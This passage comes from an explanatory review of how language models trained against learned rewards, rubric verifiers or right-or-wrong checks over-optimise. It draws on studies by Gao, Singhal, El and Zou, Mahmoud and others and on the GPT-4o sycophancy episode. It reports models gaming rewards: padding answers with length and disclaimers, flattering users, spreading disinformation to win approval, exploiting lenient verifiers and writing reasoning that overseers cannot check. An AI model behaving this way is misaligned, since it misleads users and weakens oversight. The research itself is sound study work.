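- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The numbers α and β come from fitting the curves and differ between proxies and between the two methods. A larger α means a faster rise at first, and a larger β means an earlier fall.

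In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With these values, drawing ten answers gives most of the benefit, and a developer would have to draw about 24 million to lose all of it. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

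Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it at n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to data they had already seen. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold reward's rankings only slightly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

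The experiment has one gold score, so it shows that total quality fell but not which dimension fell. If the gold score of the ibuprofen answer drops from 1 to 0.66, the answer may have become less accurate, or only longer. A dimension could also have worsened while the total was still rising. Since the gold reward is a model trained on human preferences, the results leave out any quality it doesn't measure.

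### What a KL penalty does

Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting behaviour, where they hope the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues varied the size of this penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. At a given KL divergence, a penalised model had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one but no better gold score.

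In that experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It can prevent a model from going past the peak, but it did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because a model can change a lot in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

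### Other methods and newer models

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests three of them on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

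This win rate also rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no deterioration with one of the three algorithms. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of his best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

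Rafailov and colleagues also explain how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The training objective is satisfied equally well whether the model gives each of those two answers half the probability or always gives the third, which nobody has rated. Real preference data cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so there are many unrated answers the model could favor in this way.

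Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with newer and larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Their question was how the number of comparisons, M, and the allowed KL divergence, K, jointly limit the gain. In their theoretical model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

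√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly log M, allowing more divergence doesn't help and may do harm. Collecting more comparisons also helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times as many, raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

In the experiments, the peak gold score rose with √log M, much as predicted. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, and plain log M accounted for 99.0 percent. The two fit almost equally well there, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, the fit fell to about 95 to 96 percent. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a language model on the proxy. Their results therefore bear more on the best-of-n half of Gao's work than on the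 reinforcement learning half.

### Length

Brevity is easy to measure, so researchers have followed it closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, covering general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). They compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the reward gain came from length alone.

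| Dataset | Average length before (tokens) | After | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On the WebGPT dataset, almost all the reward gained in training came from writing longer answers. This estimate is fragile because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. But even in a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, only 15 percent of the gain came from anything other than length.

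Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after ordinary training. On RLCD, the figures were 64 percent with the length-only reward and 63 percent after ordinary training.

Training for length must have changed something besides length that the judges liked. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers of 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48 percent.

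The KL penalty may be part of the explanation. Without it, the length-only model's win rate on RLCD fell from 64 to 51 percent, and its answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the original model would rarely have written. That is a more useful role than the one Gao and colleagues found. Because the penalty discourages changes from the original model's behavior, it can help preserve good qualities that the reward doesn't measure.

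Brevity was mismeasured as well as neglected, because these reward models tended to score longer answers higher. People contributed only part of this bias, since the preferred answer was the longer one only slightly more than half the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted the choice, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to a coin toss, which suggests that most of what it had learned was to favour length. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured long answers after the balancing.

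Correcting for length leaves other problems. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to their training objective, the win rate still rose and then fell.

### Factual accuracy and a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) uses a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowers people's overall rating of a text. One group of people rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and another group marked each text for the ten kinds of error.

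Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore tend to penalize a false statement about ibuprofen much less than a refusal to answer.

Part of that low weight may be an artefact of the method. Factual errors are hard to check, and the people marking errors agreed less about them than about refusals. A regression tends to underestimate the effect of a quality when its labels are noisy.

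Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves. Overall, paid raters missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text sounded confident. Across all the texts, confidence correlated with overall rating at 0.68.

Raters can thus give accuracy too little weight because they care more about other things, and they can misjudge it because a confident tone hides mistakes. Raters who lack the information to check a claim are a separate problem. Training on such ratings could make a model sound surer without making it more accurate, but the direct evidence for this is thin. Llama 2 13B, which had undergone extensive training on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had similar ratings. However, it differed from those models in many other ways, and Hosking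 and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

### Training models to win over an audience

A seller who trains a model on purchases, or a campaign that trains one on votes, rewards approval without checking whether the message is true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with Qwen and Llama models of about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, read two competing messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages, and in one version also on the audience's stated reasons.

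The audience saw the messages but not the source material, so the reward could not depend directly on whether they were true. El and Zou used GPT-4o to compare each message with its source. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the audience's reasons.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
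| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. For example, El and Zou report a 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation for Qwen, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Llama's disinformation fell under the same reward, although its posts also became more popular. This fits the earlier point that an unmeasured quality moves according to its covariance with the reward. Embellished posts may have done well among Qwen's posts but badly among Llama's.

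Some of the comparisons in the abstract are misleading. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from training for approval. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning sales pitches, its win rate rose only 0.08 percentage points above an even split, but misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Retraining a model on its own writing might change how often it misrepresents things, regardless of which messages win. Training a copy on randomly chosen messages would show how large that effect is.

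### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version flattered them. OpenAI withdrew the update. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful.

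According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update included a new reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

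On this account, the reward still covered honesty but gave it less influence than before. This resembles the earlier three-dimension example, in which almost all the effort spent on one measured quality shifted to another with a much larger reward. Adding a reward can therefore lead to neglect of other qualities, even when developers remove none of the existing rewards.

The checks before release had a similar gap. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, reports that testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly off, but trials with users were positive and OpenAI released it. Those trials measured approval, so they were unlikely to reveal problems caused by seeking approval.

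The episode is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed. Training copies of the model with and without the thumbs-up reward would isolate that reward's effect.

### Could error alone explain the fall?

In principle, mismeasurement could cause overoptimisation without any neglect. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error.

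If a proxy score is the sum of true quality and an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, choosing answers with high proxy scores improves true quality, but by less than the proxy suggests. If the two have equal variance, a rise of 2 in the proxy brings a rise of 1 in true quality. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error cannot explain their curves, because it would never make true quality fall.

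In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few errors are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If true quality, V, is light-tailed, it ends up no better than at the start.

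Suppose that before training, an answer has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t when t is large. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If training makes them occur once in a thousand, the average score rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02 because the other 999 answers in a thousand are unchanged. If the original scores instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6. A KL penalty therefore limits such increases when errors are light-tailed but barely limits them when errors are heavy-tailed.

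Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for heavy tails. Scores for random text and for ordinary model-written text looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. More thorough searches might find worse cases, but these results give little support to heavy tails as the explanation for the models tested.

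Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error X and true quality V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But Gao's gold score fell, so they conclude that error and true quality are probably not independent.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how large random errors can matter even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on those between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors. As the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that meet it approaches 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0) instead of growing without limit.

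Neglect also makes the error depend on quality. Suppose quality V is completeness plus accuracy, and the reward measures completeness perfectly but ignores accuracy. The error X is then exactly minus the accuracy. The theorem about independent errors doesn't cover this case, so it isn't evidence against neglect. And because neglect is itself a source of error, "error" and "neglect" are not strictly rival explanations. The narrower dispute is between neglect and mismeasurement.

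Even when accuracy is neglected, the total rises and then falls only if the relationship between completeness and accuracy changes as completeness increases, as in the earlier example of an answer whose later additions are guesses. If the two qualities had a joint normal distribution, average accuracy would change in a straight line as completeness increased, so the total would rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat.

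### Data that could tell neglect from error

Gao's experiment cannot show that human raters neglect anything, because the gold reward, rather than people, supplied the labels. Every quality that the gold reward measured could affect those labels, so the fall in gold reward must have come from what the proxies failed to learn. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the proxies' training data. They add that one can also see this as a proxy failing to depend on relevant features, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

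A modified version of the experiment could separate the causes. The experimenter would build the gold reward from separate scores for completeness, accuracy, relevance and brevity, then train one proxy on choices based on all four and another on choices that ignore accuracy. They would track each score during optimisation. The two explanations predict different results for an answer about ibuprofen.

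| Measurement | Raters ignore accuracy | Reward model misjudges completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy scores for two answers that differ only in accuracy | Nearly the same | Different, with the accurate answer usually higher |
| True completeness under heavy optimisation | Keeps rising | Stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising |
| Many more comparisons from the same raters | Accuracy still suffers | The peak comes later and is higher |
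| Raters who do consider accuracy | Accuracy improves | The errors about completeness remain |

The first row needs care, since a reward model may favour accurate answers for some other reason, such as a tone that often accompanies them. The third row assumes that the errors come from too little data. Gao and Aouad both found that more comparisons raised the peak gold score, as expected if the errors come from learning and the labels leave nothing out. More human labels may not have the same effect. If people rarely notice false statements, another 300,000 of their choices would mostly make the reward model more consistent in failing to penalise them.

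## What happens when the reward is a written list of criteria?

A learned reward model produces a score without showing which qualities the score depends on. With a rubric, anyone can read each criterion and its weight, so it is easier to tell whether a quality was measured badly or not measured at all.

### One model, two verifiers and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Some runs used 12,519 medical questions and others used 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a machine-generated collection. Every criterion had a positive weight, so the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that belonged to criteria the verifier marked as met.

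The four main runs differed only in the subject (medicine or science) and the verifier. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects but costs much more to run. The panel, which was not used in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

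### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at which criteria the verifier had started to credit since the previous check. Their exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40 percent.

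| Subject | Weak verifier, start to end of training | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The rate showed no upward trend with the strong verifier. With the weak one, the panel judged that most new credit late in training was for criteria the answers did not meet.

The rate can rise without answers getting worse, because once real improvement stops, the verifier's chance errors make up a larger share of new credit even if they are no more common than before. The panel's own scores are more informative. In the medical run, training against the weak verifier still helped overall, but the last 200 steps did not. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the verifier's score kept rising.

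Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, changed in a similar way. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong verifier, it peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of wrong credit. In 36 percent, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, such as one that mentioned blood pressure when the criterion also covered the kidneys. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. When the researchers repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the exploitation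 rate again rose by about 25 percentage points.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much a verifier's credit depends on what the answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82 percent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70 percent. When either verifier provided the reward for training Qwen3-8B, the reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell.

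In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a single error to the reward to test its effect. They added 0.5 to an answer's usual rubric score if it had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature while its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. Training without the bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the other two settings, the model did not learn to produce the feature, perhaps because it rarely did so to begin with.

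The model picked up a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, but didn't exploit self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, until step 478. This fits the covariance rule, because early training makes whatever accompanies high scores more common. But an artificial bonus this large and consistent probably does more harm than a typical verifier error.

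### When the verifier is right and the answer is worse

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for neglect in the medical run with the strong verifier. The panel compared the original and trained models' answers to 500 questions, first with the rubric and then without it. Excluding ties left 432 questions. With the rubric, most of the panel preferred the trained model on 373 of them (86 percent). Without it, most preferred the original model on 355 (82 percent). The paper's text gives 85.8 and 78.4 percent, apparently from a different count.

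In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated each quality from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change when the same two models answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
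| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three panel members found that completeness improved while correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality declined. On HealthBench, the reversal was much weaker. When judging without a rubric, the panel preferred the original model on 57 percent of the questions that had a clear winner.

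The verifier's accuracy also affected these qualities. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak verifier, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The stronger verifier therefore prevented more than half of the decline in both fields, and Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the rest to the rubrics.

### Criteria that reward presence

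Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6 percent. The imbalance is understandable, since an expert can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead.

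Nearly half of the total weight was on criteria that require a specific statement. These criteria check whether that statement is correct, but they don't penalize false claims elsewhere in the response.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A model can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer, regardless of the patient's problem.

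Criteria that required the verifier to check for errors carried only 3.6 percent of the rubrics' weight, much like the insurance company's tiny bonus for outstanding work. The share of these criteria that the answers met rose slightly, from 36.2 to 39.1 percent, although the panel's ratings of correctness fell.

The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is only a correlation, because no run changed the mix of criteria. Ratings of the separate qualities fell less on HealthBench than on the other questions, possibly because the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length against 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects on HealthBench are consistent with its more balanced rubrics, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5 percent of the weight. That balance cannot explain why the ratings fell less, because the model never trained on those rubrics and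 the judges who rated the separate qualities never saw them.

### How much of the decline is length?

In the main medical comparison, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual questions through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). But the proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of these criteria met (−0.01).

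The panel's scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a longer answer can score lower even if each claim is just as reliable. One or two errors earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and scores 5, while an answer with 60 claims has six errors and scores 1. The count may still be what matters to a patient, who could act on any of the six errors, but the remedy might then be a shorter answer rather than a better-informed model.

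The researchers also instructed the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible, but it means the overall rating partly reflects how the researchers chose to weigh completeness against accuracy.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests length more directly by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical rubrics. It scores answers on HealthBench's question-specific criteria and on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and easy to find. Training raised the smaller model's score on the question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three repeats. The larger model's score on the physicians' criteria fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance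 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

Training had lengthened the smaller model's answers from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When the experimenters halved the length limit during training, answers shrank to 6,800 characters, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1. This is good evidence that cutting length alone doesn't restore quality, though length may still be part of the cause, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the original model's. A strong KL penalty cut answers to 4,100 characters and brought the score back up to 49.3, but it also kept the model from learning most of what it otherwise would have.

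### Missing criteria, or criteria added up badly?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the reward adds criteria together. In a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting several easy ones. For example, telling a patient to seek urgent care may require a correct diagnosis, while reminding them to drink water requires almost no medical reasoning, yet the two can earn similar credit.

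Before any training, the experimenters edited answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of deleting the advice and adding the test are no larger than noise.

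They then trained the smaller model with several versions of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily and less useful ones cut | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
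| Weighted sum plus one criterion on answering the question directly and staying in scope | 34.2 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss without changing their wording, so omissions cannot fully explain it. But adding one missing criterion recovered almost as much. This improvement is less surprising because the added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, but it still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that omissions matter.

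The weighted sum behaves like the tradeoff proxies that Cross and colleagues studied, which include everything people care about but trade one thing off against another at the wrong rate. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria left the rate fixed and did not help. The grouped reward gives no credit for an easy item if the answer fails the rest of its group, so the model gains less from collecting such items. *Scoring Higher* changes the reward by regrouping existing criteria, whereas *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training.

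### Other subjects and other judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar rise and fall with Qwen3-8B before testing their remedy, which randomly omits criteria during training. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded more strictly on the same benchmark criteria. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent. In science, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak. The late science answers all reached the length limit, and much of their text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. The replication is not fully independent, because Yunzhong He and Scale AI were involved in both studies.

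The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* vary much more by subject. Besides medicine, the experimenters trained models for science, dialogue and writing, and scored all four on general criteria such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. Scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who compared whole answers without a rubric also strongly preferred the trained model's writing. The experimenters don't know why writing improved. The writing rubrics also rewarded extra material, so rewarding added content doesn't always make answers worse.

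In science, the two judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original in 151 and the trained model in only 15, with no consistent preference in the rest. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed these qualities differently. Whether training caused an overall loss can therefore depend on the judge.

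All these judges are language models. On separate sets of answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's rubric-based judgements with those of medical and science experts. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong verifier scored about 80 and the weak one about 75. These scores support the distinction between the two verifiers but don't show that the panel is more accurate than the strong one. The experts also didn't repeat the comparison made without a rubric, and the evidence for neglect depends on that comparison.

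For the medical result in *Scoring Higher*, scores on the physicians' criteria fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when the judge came from the same model family as the training verifier. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

Another reason for caution is that the tests that found neglect used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants. A larger model may add twenty correct facts about ibuprofen where a small one adds fifteen correct facts and five mistakes. The same rubric would then reduce accuracy less, but the patient would still have to find the warning about blood pressure among the twenty facts.

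## What is lost when only correct answers or passing tests count?

Software can often score a model's work in mathematics and programming against an answer key or a test suite, a set of checks on what the code does. With an answer key, the reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The weak verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments disagreed with the reference panel on about one medical criterion in six. By contrast, a program that compares two numbers hardly ever makes a mistake, so scoring errors are an unlikely cause if solutions get worse in some other way during training. Developers do have to choose problems that the program can check reliably. For *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) kept only maths problems with numerical answers because their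 checker made too many mistakes on other kinds.

### Solutions that people struggle to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school maths problems. Apart from a small KL penalty, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. They then showed paid contractors solutions the model wrote before training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct.

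Before the model was trained, contractors could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones, but they became slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training the text was largely unintelligible, although it still ended in the right answer. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

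The time limit probably explains some of the decline, since a longer solution takes longer to read. Someone with ten minutes might have done better, though extra time helps less when the text makes little sense.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a fuller reward, which combined correctness with a score from a much smaller model trained to predict whether solutions were correct. After several rounds, contractors could check the solutions as well as before training. The model solved many more problems than at the start, but fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". Whether it is acceptable depends on what the solutions are for. A teacher needs solutions that pupils can follow, but unreadable working doesn't matter to someone who only wants the final number.

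*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines a related quality, whether a second model can predict the answer from the reasoning alone, in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It concludes that rewarding outcomes is not enough to ensure this. This claim is weaker than Kirchner's, because training can fail to guarantee a quality without reducing it.

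### Why a right-or-wrong reward gives no reason to admit doubt

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Suppose its answer has a probability p of being right, and it states a confidence of q. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The reward does not depend on the stated confidence q, so the model earns the same reward whether it claims to be certain or admits that it is guessing. Declining to answer earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

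Damani and colleagues add a penalty known as the Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated probability. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

R = c − (q − c)².

The penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. The expected reward is therefore

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the answer's true chance of being right. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

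Suppose a model can give one of three answers to a question. The first has a 60 percent chance of being right, the second has a 30 percent chance, and the third is certainly wrong.

| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
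| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only correctness is rewarded, the first two rows score the same. If only the Brier penalty applies, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores best, because that forecast is always accurate. Only the combined reward favours the better answer with an honestly stated confidence of 60 percent.

A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest probabilities, but it has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for a right answer. With natural logarithms, the honest 60 percent answer would earn about −0.07, less than the 0 for the deliberately wrong one.

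### Calibration before and after training

The derivation shows that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage calibration, but not that training with it makes calibration worse. To test whether it does, Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B for correctness and another with the combined reward. Both copies trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. They also tested both copies on six other sets of questions.

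The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
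| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
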